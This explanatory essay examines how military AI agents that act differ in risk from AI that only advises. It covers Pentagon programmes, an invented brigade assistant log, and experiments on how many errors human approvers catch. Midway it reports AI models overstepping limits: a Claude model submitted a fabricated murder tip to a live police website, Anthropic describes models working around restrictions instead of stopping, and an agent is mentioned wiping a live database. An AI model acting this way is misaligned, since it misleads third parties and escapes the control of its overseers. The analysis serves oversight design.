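# Why AI agents that act pose different military risks from AI that advises

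## What it means for a military AI system to recommend or to act

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both to advise people and to carry out tasks. A system recommends when its output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. It acts when its output changes something outside the system, for example by turning a camera, sending an order to a unit, or disconnecting a server from a network. The distinction is often hard to apply because one piece of software can do both within the same minute. It matters for risk because a wrong recommendation does little harm until someone follows it, whereas a wrong action takes effect even if nobody has noticed the mistake.

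### Command, targeting and the software that serves them

Command and control is how a commander directs forces through people, procedures and communications. Staff at a headquarters assemble reports from patrols, aircraft and satellites into a picture of the situation and work out possible courses of action. The commander picks one, orders go out, and units report what happened. Much of this work concerns fuel, routes and radio frequencies, not attack. The part that concerns attack is called the kill chain, which consists of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, striking it and assessing the result.

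A decision support system is software that analyses information and recommends an action, leaving a person to decide and carry it out. It is one remedy for a long-standing problem, which is that military staffs collect more information than they can read. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his people often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The best-known American decision support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Its users doubled to more than 100,000 during 2026 as the US military used it in the war with Iran, according to Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

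An autonomous weapon system, at the other end of the range, selects and engages targets without further human action once activated. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

AI agents are newer and fit neither description well. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools that change things outside itself. Today's agents are usually built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An agent need not be connected to a weapon. The everyday examples in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* are a scheduled search and an email campaign.

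### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting an ordinary program around it. That program holds the goal and a list of tools for tasks such as searching a database, moving a camera or sending a message, and each tool has a fixed format for requests.

Suppose a brigade headquarters has set an agent to watch the road that a supply convoy will take in forty minutes. The agent works in a repeating cycle of reading, planning, using a tool and checking. First, the surrounding program feeds the model the goal, the latest pictures from a patrol drone and a log of recent sightings. The pictures show a pickup truck stopped beside a culvert. The model then plans a short list of steps, beginning with a search for earlier sightings of the same truck. It writes a search request in the agreed format, and the program runs the search, which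 finds that a similar truck was seen near an ambush two days ago. The program feeds this result back to the model, which checks it against the goal and finds that the trucks match only in colour and make. The cycle then starts again, this time with a request to bring the drone's camera closer.

In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) describe the same cycle as "perceive, reason, act, and learn" and point out that people may play a smaller part in each round.

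The request to move the camera is a line of text. The agent has made a recommendation if the program puts that line on an operator's screen, and has acted if the program sends it to the drone. The model does the same thing in both cases, so telling an advising system from an acting one requires looking at what happens to the model's output as well as at the model itself.

### Four functions and one suspicious vehicle

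Engineers could describe such differences long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted designers to have an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They also argued that automation changes the work people do and doesn't just reduce it.

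The pickup by the culvert shows how the same software looks at two settings.

| Function | Set to advise | Set to act |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | An operator steers the drone; the software reads the video | The software steers the drone |
| Analysing it | The software compares the truck with earlier sightings and estimates the threat | The software does the same |
| Choosing an action | The software ranks the options (keep watching, divert the convoy, send a patrol, strike) and an officer picks one | The software picks one |
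| Carrying it out | The officer radios the convoy | The software sends the convoy a new route |

The second row is the same at both settings. The software could mistake a farmer's truck for the one at the ambush at either setting, and better analysis would help equally in both. The settings differ in what could stop the mistake from affecting the convoy. Many settings are also possible in between. A headquarters might let the software steer the drone and leave everything else to people, or let it send new routes but never propose a strike. At the acting setting, the officer still has a job, but it changes from working out routes to watching the routes a machine has worked out, which is the kind of change Parasuraman and his colleagues had in mind.

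The officer can watch in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. The new route sits on the officer's screen, and if the officer is busy, the convoy drives on towards the culvert. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the officer is busy, the new route goes out after, say, thirty seconds, and the convoy turns. The practical difference is what happens when nobody responds. Only a human in the loop provides an approval step, a point at which the system does nothing further until a named person approves. This is not always safer, because an unanswered request can leave the convoy on a dangerous road. Without an approval step, however, a false match that the officer misses can send the convoy down a worse one.

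Both phrases come from the debate over weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop and engages only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop who can halt the engagement. A fully autonomous weapon leaves the human out of the loop. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, which fits the four functions, since a person chooses the target and the missile carries out the rest.

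Weapons can also run at more than one setting. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can fly a whole mission themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put the human in the loop. An interview and some marketing are thin evidence, but the two accounts are compatible if the drones can do more than their users currently allow. It can be hard to establish from outside which setting a weapon used, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator performs its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on the drone's use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked without any link to an operator, which STM disputes.

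Phrases such as "human in the loop" need even more care when applied to agents. A missile or an attack drone has one decisive moment, and it is reasonable to ask what role a human plays in it. An agent may take forty steps towards a goal and need approval for two, so "human in the loop" accurately describes only those two steps. David Deptula, a retired air force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it, and that what matters is whether people keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. This distinction works well for the strike itself. It is less useful for the software that steered the drone and diverted the convoy, because that software did more than support people but controlled no weapon.

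### What the United States is building

The US government has committed to AI agents in command work. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, ordered its forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects to set the pace. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

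The memorandum is mainly about speed. Pete Hegseth, the secretary who issued it, wrote that "speed wins" and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum does not distinguish between systems that advise and systems that act when it weighs these risks, which seems a real gap. People will reject some of the bad suggestions that a poorly aligned adviser makes, whereas a poorly aligned agent that can send orders will turn the same errors directly into orders.

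Agent Network started in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors are Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

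This can be reconciled with the phrase "kill chain execution". In the January wording, which the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office also uses on its page, the agents provide management and decision support during execution, which can mean helping the people who carry it out. On this reading, Agent Network is a large decision support system built out of agents. But the department's assurance covers only selecting and striking targets. The announcement leaves open whether the agents may also redirect a sensor, alter an entry in a system they scan, or pass a message to a unit, and it is unclear whether such steps count as decisions under the general statement that commanders decide everything.

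Agents are spreading beyond this one project. The same office has a separate project for agents in administrative work. In May 2026, CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, issued joint guidance on agents with American and allied security agencies because organisations increasingly use them in critical settings (CISA, 2026). The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

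### What advocates expect, and what worries the doubters

The case for agents in headquarters rests mostly on saving time. Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey, two military fellows at Harvard, made it in *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2024. They expected agents to consider more planning factors than a human staff can, reorder target lists as conditions change, predict shortages of fuel and munitions, and keep track of the enemy's likely moves when tired planners fall back on familiar ones. They also hoped that agents would be less prone to groupthink and to telling superiors what they want to hear. Those uses are all advice, but under their last proposal agents would also act. Once a commander had chosen a plan, agents would write the orders that follow from it and send them out, saving hundreds of staff hours in each planning cycle. They reported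 no trial behind the figure, so it is best read as a hope. Still, it shows why a headquarters might want agents to act, since much of the expected saving comes from routine work after the decision and would shrink if an officer had to read every order before it went out.

Farnell and Coffey acknowledged that much about the risks was still unknown and argued that letting a rival get there first would be the greater danger. Elise Annett and James Giordano, writing at the National Defense University, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that military command needs predictability, and that an agent that does something nobody programmed or foresaw may exceed its commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They add that commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down, and that systems built for speed may take this ability away, especially once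 both sides have them. They would keep AI in a supporting role. They argue from the nature of command and offer no test results, so their essay describes what could go wrong but gives little indication of how often.

Experience outside the military partly supports both sides. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One about watching agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, and about a company whose agent wiped a live database. Pashkov thinks the danger comes from a confident agent with no limits, no log of its actions and no person answerable for them. The same article quotes the former software executive Vishal Sikka, who doubts that language models can do such tasks reliably at all, because a model can perform only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. That limit is real, but it restricts agents less than it might seem to,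 because they can work through a problem in many steps and hand exact calculations to other programs.

### Why the word "agentic" causes trouble

Buyers and overseers can learn little from the usual label, "agentic", about whether a system advises or acts, because companies use it for very different things. *Lost in Definition*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares leading firms' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning, learning from feedback and reliance on a language model. The firms agree only that an agent must have some autonomy, and they mean different things by autonomy. IBM and OpenAI do not count chatbots as agents, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to.

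Atalan and his co-authors describe three problems caused by loose use of the word "agentic". Testers cannot set a common standard when the word covers everything from a short script to a system that runs by itself. Procurement officers who ask for "agentic capabilities" may get little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than they expected. Lawyers and evaluators may not know which reviews to apply. The phrase "agentic warfare", which the company Scale AI promotes, is an example of this ambiguity. Just Security reports that Scale AI's agents would "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps, and would also propose courses of action for commanders to choose from. The phrase therefore covers both acting and advising, and it is unclear where either would fall in the Pentagon's categories, which depend on who selects a target. The directive that sets out those categories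 excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

CSIS proposes recording where a product sits in an organisation's work instead of asking whether it is an agent. Vendors would have to state in writing whether the product generates options, routes information or executes decisions, what it may start by itself, what needs a person's approval, and who is responsible when it acts. Agents that use tools on critical systems would face the hardest tests. This is a clear improvement on the label, since vendors would have to disclose the approval setting, which is what mattered in the pickup example. The proposal is less convincing where it allows lighter testing for tools that only advise. CSIS itself warns of a planning assistant that a military organisation buys as a simple aid, and that ends up reducing debate among the staff and blurring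 who is responsible for a bad plan.

Keeping such records accurate may be harder than writing them. A sheet that a vendor fills in at the time of sale goes out of date as soon as a unit connects the software to another tool, and people across the Defense Department are already beginning to build their own agents. An intelligence security official there, though enthusiastic about the possibilities, told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. By the same account, governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

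## Telling which outputs of a command assistant are already actions

A headquarters that finds the label "agentic" of little help can instead examine each output of its software. It can ask what changes outside the system if nobody intervenes, who notices the change, and which options are no longer available afterwards.

### The action test

A command assistant's output is an action if it changes something outside the system when nobody intervenes, and a recommendation otherwise. Suppose the duty officer goes to breakfast just as an output appears. If the officer returns and everything outside the system is as it would have been without that output, the software made a recommendation. If a drone has moved, a platoon has set off or a neighbouring headquarters has changed its plan, the software acted. How much the action matters depends on who notices and what is lost. If a drone turns the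 wrong way in front of its crew, they lose a few seconds. The same turn could do much more harm at night, if the crew is busy and loses its only view of a bridge.

Almost every output changes something trivial, such as a line in a log, so a change should make an output an action only if some person or machine outside the system relies on the thing that changed. An output to a person is a recommendation only if that person knows it is a suggestion and is responsible for judging it. An officer at the assistant's screen knows that software wrote the suggestion and has the job of accepting or rejecting it. A company commander who receives "move to the crossroads" from the brigade's account could also refuse, but the commander's job is to move, not to check the software.

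### Drafted orders

A drafted order that waits for a click changes the commander's choice, even though it passes as a recommendation because no unit moves until someone approves it. Without a draft, moving a unit takes staff work and leaving it in place takes none. With a draft, moving the unit takes one click, while any different move still has to be written, so the draft becomes the default. It can also have effects before anyone approves it. If subordinate staffs can see drafts in a shared system, some will start preparing, and a platoon that has packed up its equipment is less free to do something else for the next hour.

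The harm from a careless click depends on which order it releases. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented system that tracks the state of units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them without waiting for a request. One proposal would send a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another would, one hour before the main force attacks, remove the unit that watches that force's front or flank to give early warning. Anyone who sorts outputs by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might check only one of them.

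The action test tells the two moves apart better, but only after someone has approved them. If someone approves the maintenance move by mistake, repairs slow down, but the logistics staff will probably notice within the day and the unit can drive back. If the mistake is sending away the screening unit, the attackers may discover it by coming under fire from a direction they thought someone was watching, and the unit may by then be too far away to return in time.

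Richard and colleagues conclude that the system exercises "whatever authority its tools enable", whether or not a commander has authorised it. This goes further than their own scenario, in which the software only proposes moves to the commander. If it can do no more than that, the main force keeps its screen until someone agrees to the move. The conclusion does hold if the software also has a tool that sends orders, even one that its users never meant it to use for this purpose. Whoever classifies a drafted order should therefore check what the software's network account has permission to do, even if the manual describes the software as "proposing" moves.

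### Sensor tasking

A request to a sensor is already an action, though it is easy to mistake for analysis because the software seems only to be collecting information. Most headquarters have far fewer sensors than questions, so sending a drone to look at a farm can take it away from watching a bridge. The request can also give away information to an opponent. People on the ground can often hear or see a small drone, and a radar gives off a signal when it is switched on, so watching one valley closely may suggest that an attack will come through it.

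Sensor tasking also determines what the commander will see next. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, software maintains the shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It draws on surface radar, surveillance aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and reports from allies, and it chooses which of these to query based on where it estimates the picture has gaps. Nobody orders any of this. The software both assesses how complete the picture is and decides how to complete it. If it wrongly rates an area as well covered, it will not request more data on that area, and the officers will see a map that looks complete.

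This makes "who notices?" hard to answer for sensor tasking. The crew of a surveillance aircraft will see that they have a new course, but nobody will see the fishing boat they would have found on the old one. The loss is also permanent in a narrow sense, because no later flight can record what happened in that area during that hour. A submarine that has to transmit to answer a query may also give away its position.

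The test establishes only that the choice of where to point sensors has effects before anyone reviews it, not that software makes the choice badly. Software may well choose better than a tired watch officer, and leaving a drone over an empty road because nobody had time to move it also wastes the drone. But a system that steers sensors is still an acting system, even if it leaves every other decision to people and everything it displays to the commander is advice.

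### Orders to machines in plain language

The US government wants to extend this kind of tasking from single sensors to whole fleets. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a prize challenge with the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into "machine execution" by many vehicles. At present, according to Breaking Defense, a trained operator has to steer an unmanned vehicle by remote control for all but the simplest tasks. An orchestrator would in theory let one service member without special training direct a whole group.

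Unlike with a drafted order, the person speaks first here and the software works out the details afterwards. If an officer says, "Watch both ends of the valley until noon and stay out of sight," the software must still choose the vehicles, their routes and heights, and what counts as out of sight. The officer has approved the sentence but not the coordinates the software produces from it. If those coordinates go straight to the vehicles, they are actions, even though a human gave the original order. They would be recommendations if the software first drew the routes on a map and waited for the officer to confirm them.

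Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, said in the DIU announcement that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". He also wants effects at greater speed and tempo. An officer can meet both aims with two vehicles, because checking two routes takes seconds. With fifty vehicles whose routes change every few minutes, the officer would have to check far more routes or accept a much poorer understanding of what the system is doing. The announcement leaves the entrants to solve this problem.

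### Messages to subordinates, allies and outsiders

A message takes effect through what people do after reading it. Richard and colleagues describe a system that coordinates headquarters at three levels, from the one that sets the aims of a campaign down to those that direct the fighting. It passes guidance downwards and adjusts priorities and resources as events unfold, without waiting for each level to ask. A change near the top then leads the headquarters below to give their own units new tasks. They use a definition in which command means setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control means adjusting those conditions as the situation develops. Reordering priorities is control, so the software takes over part of the commander's job without anyone having decided to hand it over.

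People at every level will see that the priorities have changed, but they can't easily tell whether the change is right. The new list would look the same whether the software reordered it because of new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent. Asking who notices an action is therefore too lenient a test, and it is better to ask who would notice that the action was wrong, and how. In this scenario, the error would probably be noticed only by someone who knows both the commander's intent and the latest intelligence, and who has time to compare them with the list.

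Getting allies and outside bodies to disregard a message is harder still, because they know less about how it was produced and the headquarters cannot simply order them to ignore it. A civilian case from 2026 shows how such a message can go out. The American company Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July the model came to a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It filled in and submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, described the tip more bluntly as an invented witness statement.

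This was plainly an action by the action test, because a false statement entered police records without anyone intervening. The police did not notice, and learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. The detection lag is the time between a wrong action and the moment a responsible person notices it. Here it was at most 81 days, since someone at Anthropic may have noticed sooner. The damage was slight because the tip was marked as spam and never went on to the police. Had detectives received it, they could have lost days looking for a witness who did not exist, and a correction in October would have come too late to prevent that.

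The test run presumably did not require a real tip, and the same text would have served just as well unsent. The text became an action because the form was live. Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and this addresses that cause. The company is also changing how it trains its models, but this remedy is less certain because it depends on the model behaving differently next time.

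The tip was not the only incident of its kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases it found into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the impact of every case to be minimal. According to Fortune, the report describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases don't establish an error rate for a military assistant, but they suggest that a headquarters testing one should first find out whether practice messages can reach a real inbox.

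### One hour in an assistant's log

The US Army is already building a platform where outputs like these would mix. Its Next Generation Command and Control system puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors behind a single interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The applications handle radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drones and unit tracking, and soldiers see the results on tablets. The Army has asked for $4 billion for fiscal year 2027 to continue testing and building the system.

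In a recent test of the platform, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. Under the action test, this was an action because the software isolated the application before anybody knew that anything was wrong with it. It was also defensible, because the investigators knew about it, they could presumably restore the application later, and waiting for a person might have let an intruder spread. Classifying an output as an action doesn't mean a person should have approved it first.

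In the invented log below, a brigade is due to attack at 07:00. Its assistant can read reports, write to the map on the soldiers' tablets, steer two drones, send messages and draft orders. Orders for supply vehicles go out five minutes after drafting unless somebody cancels them. All other orders go out only when somebody clicks to send them.

| Time | Output | What changes if nobody intervenes | Who would notice a mistake | What is lost | Class |
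|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:02 | Summarises the night's patrol reports for the intelligence officer | Nothing | The officer, by opening the reports | Nothing | Recommendation |
| 05:08 | Ranks three routes for the ammunition trucks | Nothing; the trucks wait | The logistics officer | A little time, if the officer is slow | Recommendation |
| 05:14 | Moves a drone from a bridge to a farm | The bridge goes unwatched | Perhaps the drone's crew | Any sight of who crosses in the meantime | Action |
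| 05:19 | Asks a neighbouring brigade's system how much fuel it can spare | Possibly nothing; possibly a person over there has to answer | The neighbour, if a person reads it | The chance to keep a fuel shortage quiet | Borderline |
| 05:25 | Drafts an order to move a repair platoon | Nothing | The operations officer | Nothing | Recommendation |
| 05:31 | Drafts an order to send two fuel trucks forward | The trucks leave at 05:36 | The drivers, if the destination looks odd | The use of the trucks elsewhere that morning | Action |
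| 05:38 | Changes a vehicle on the map from "unknown" to "hostile" | Every tablet shows an enemy vehicle | Anyone who happens to know whose it is | Nothing, unless someone fires at it | Action |
| 05:44 | Tells an allied battalion that a crossing will open at 06:30 | The battalion starts to move | The battalion, on finding the crossing closed | An hour, and some of the ally's trust | Action |
| 05:50 | Drafts an order moving the screening company, in a batch of nine drafts with one "approve all" button | Nothing until someone clicks | The operations officer, if he or she opens that draft | After the click, early warning for the attack | Borderline |
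| 05:57 | Files a patrol report as a duplicate, which removes it from the commander's feed | The commander never sees it | The patrol leader, after hearing nothing back | The hour in which the report was useful | Action |

The fuel request at 05:19 is borderline because its class depends on who or what receives it. If the neighbour's system automatically returns a stored figure, the request is a harmless lookup. If a supply officer reads it, it is a message to an outsider, who may start setting fuel aside or conclude that an attack is close. The brigade would have to find out which happens, and until then it would be sensible to treat the request as an action.

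The draft order for the screening company at 05:50 is hard to classify because of how it is approved. Formally it is a recommendation, like the one for the repair platoon at 05:25, since nothing moves until an officer clicks. But an officer who clicks "approve all" makes one decision about nine orders and may have read only two of them. In that case, the click shows little more about the other seven than that somebody was at the desk. Moving this draft out of the batch would make it clearly a recommendation again and would take perhaps half a minute.

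The changed map symbol and the filed report count as actions because other people rely on the map and the feed, even though both look like analysis and a vendor might well describe them that way. The summary at 05:02 may omit as much as the filing at 05:57, but it leaves the original reports where the intelligence officer expects to find them. Axios found that some soldiers in the Army's exercise kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard gives soldiers an independent record to check a wrong symbol against, but they may stop keeping such records as they come to trust the tablets.

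None of the five clear actions in the log is a strike. The Pentagon says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and the same is arguably true of this assistant for the whole hour, although changing the symbol comes close to selecting a target. The log is an invented example, so its mix of actions and recommendations is not evidence about real systems. The mix would also change if the brigade extended the five-minute timer to all its orders, because the repair platoon's order would then become an action without any change to the model.

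### Whether staff officers have always done this

Someone who has served in a headquarters may think such an assistant adds nothing new. Staff officers have long drafted orders that commanders signed without reading them fully, and junior officers have long decided where to point a drone's sensors next and sent messages in the commander's name. These were also actions by the action test, and armies have lived with the risk.

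The objection is right about the types of output. A wrong message to an ally does the same damage whether a person or software wrote it, and a headquarters could usefully run the action test on its human staff. If a commander has let a captain steer the drones for years and now gives software the same job with the same limits, it is fair to compare their performance, and the software might do better.

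But the arrangements armies have around a staff officer do not automatically carry over to software. A captain gets authority through an appointment and usually knows where it ends, while software gets it through whatever tools somebody has connected. Richard and colleagues argue that bringing in agents changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what, often without the organisation explicitly deciding to change them.

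Staff sections also check each other's work when they coordinate. In one example, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans can assume different timetables or different positions for the same troops. Human planners might find such conflicts while coordinating, but they lose that chance when software does the coordinating. Engineers could presumably build a comparison of timetables back in, but only if somebody first realises that the old check existed.

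Using agents in place of staff officers also changes who is responsible. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Cody Nichols, who runs dozens of agents as a hobby, argues that commanders should treat them as subordinates. Yet he accepts that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable for it and that an agent does not, so the commander must own all of the risk. Commanders already answer for their staffs' mistakes, but replacing a captain with an agent removes a second answerable person. A captain has a career and a conscience, and may therefore ask whether the commander really wants to move the screening company at six in the morning.

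Experience with people is also a poor guide to which of an agent's outputs need checking. Nichols cites results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can reasonably assume that a captain who plans a river crossing well can also copy a grid reference correctly. These results suggest that the same assumption about an agent would be unsafe, although two failures on one small task are not much evidence.

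## Measuring how many errors a human approval step catches

An approval step lets a person block a system's recommendations before they take effect. The protection it gives depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the approver stops.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a system makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and the approver has a catch rate of c. The number of errors that get through is:

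N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. With no approver, all 20 errors take effect. An approver who catches 70% of them stops 14 and lets 6 through, while one who catches 10% stops 2 and lets 18 through. A policy document would describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop, but with the weaker approver, almost as many errors take effect as with no approver.

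Approvers also reject some correct recommendations. If they reject a share f of them, the headquarters loses N × (1 − e) × f good recommendations. With f at 5%, that is 49 out of 980, more than three times the 14 errors that the better approver stopped. Losing that many to stop 14 errors could fail to be worthwhile for truck routes, where a mistake may waste only some fuel. It could be well worthwhile for air strikes, although wrongly withholding a strike can also lead to deaths.

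A catch rate means little without f, the share of correct recommendations the officer rejects. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an officer who rejects 30% of all recommendations at random would catch about 6 errors and reject about 294 correct recommendations. The officer is exercising judgment only if they are more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

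Psychologists have for decades studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out. The experiments closest to an approval step for agents come from civilian work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

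Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference to the share caught. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference in checking time was smaller.

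*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people accept an agent's wrong answers and reject its right ones. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged finished answers from a web-searching agent, using three different displays of its work. They caught between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on the display, and accepted between 83% and 100% of the right ones. The team then used these results to design a new display and tested it on twelve other people. People found errors faster with the new display, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which means little with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it than people using the old display.

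Doctors have also missed errors in AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

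The table applies these results to the 20 errors in the base example. It counts an error as caught only if the radiologist gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion. This slightly understates how many errors radiologists catch, since they could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

| Reviewers | Share of items that were wrong | Catch rate | Errors getting through, out of 20 |
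|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner programmers (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 4 in 6 | 17% | 17 |
| Advanced programmers (same experiment) | 4 in 6 | 57% | 9 |
| Technology workers checking a web agent (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 2 in 3 | 39–65% | 7–12 |
| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 12 in 50 | 20% | 16 |
| Very experienced radiologists (same experiment) | 12 in 50 | 46% | 11 |

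None of these groups reached 70%, and all of them encountered errors far more often than an officer would with a system that is wrong 2% of the time. People seem to check less as errors become rarer. In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint. It agrees with older research, summarised in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

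Better software may not reduce the number of errors that get through, because the approver may relax and catch a smaller share of them. If a new version halves the error rate to 1% and the approver still catches 70% of errors, 3 errors get through per 1,000 cases instead of 6. If the catch rate falls to 40%, 6 still get through. Nobody has shown that military approvers relax this much, but a headquarters that measures only the software would not know if they did.

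There are also reasons to expect officers to do better than these figures suggest. One programmer said the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have been checked more. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had reason to hurry and no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, so their results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding.

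### Why a reviewer needs separate evidence

Approvers who look only at what the system gives them can work hard and still catch few errors. In one of the programming tasks, the agent had to total a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent defects, participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of 71 cases, but their checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those, they misread the evidence.

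The same thing could happen with the pickup truck by the culvert. Suppose the assistant matches the truck to one seen near an earlier ambush, and shows the officer the drone picture, the old sighting and a sensible argument connecting the two. If the assistant has retrieved the wrong sighting, everything on the screen will still be consistent, so the officer can catch a mistake in the argument but not in the record it relies on. A radio call to the patrol that reported the ambush might expose the error in a minute, because the patrol's memory does not depend on the assistant's search.

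A good account of the system's reasoning can lead people to miss more errors. In the web-agent study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. People caught the smallest share of errors with the display that focused most on the process, although the tasks also differed between displays. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and people defer more when an output is hard to verify independently. Similarly, Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some software developers treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

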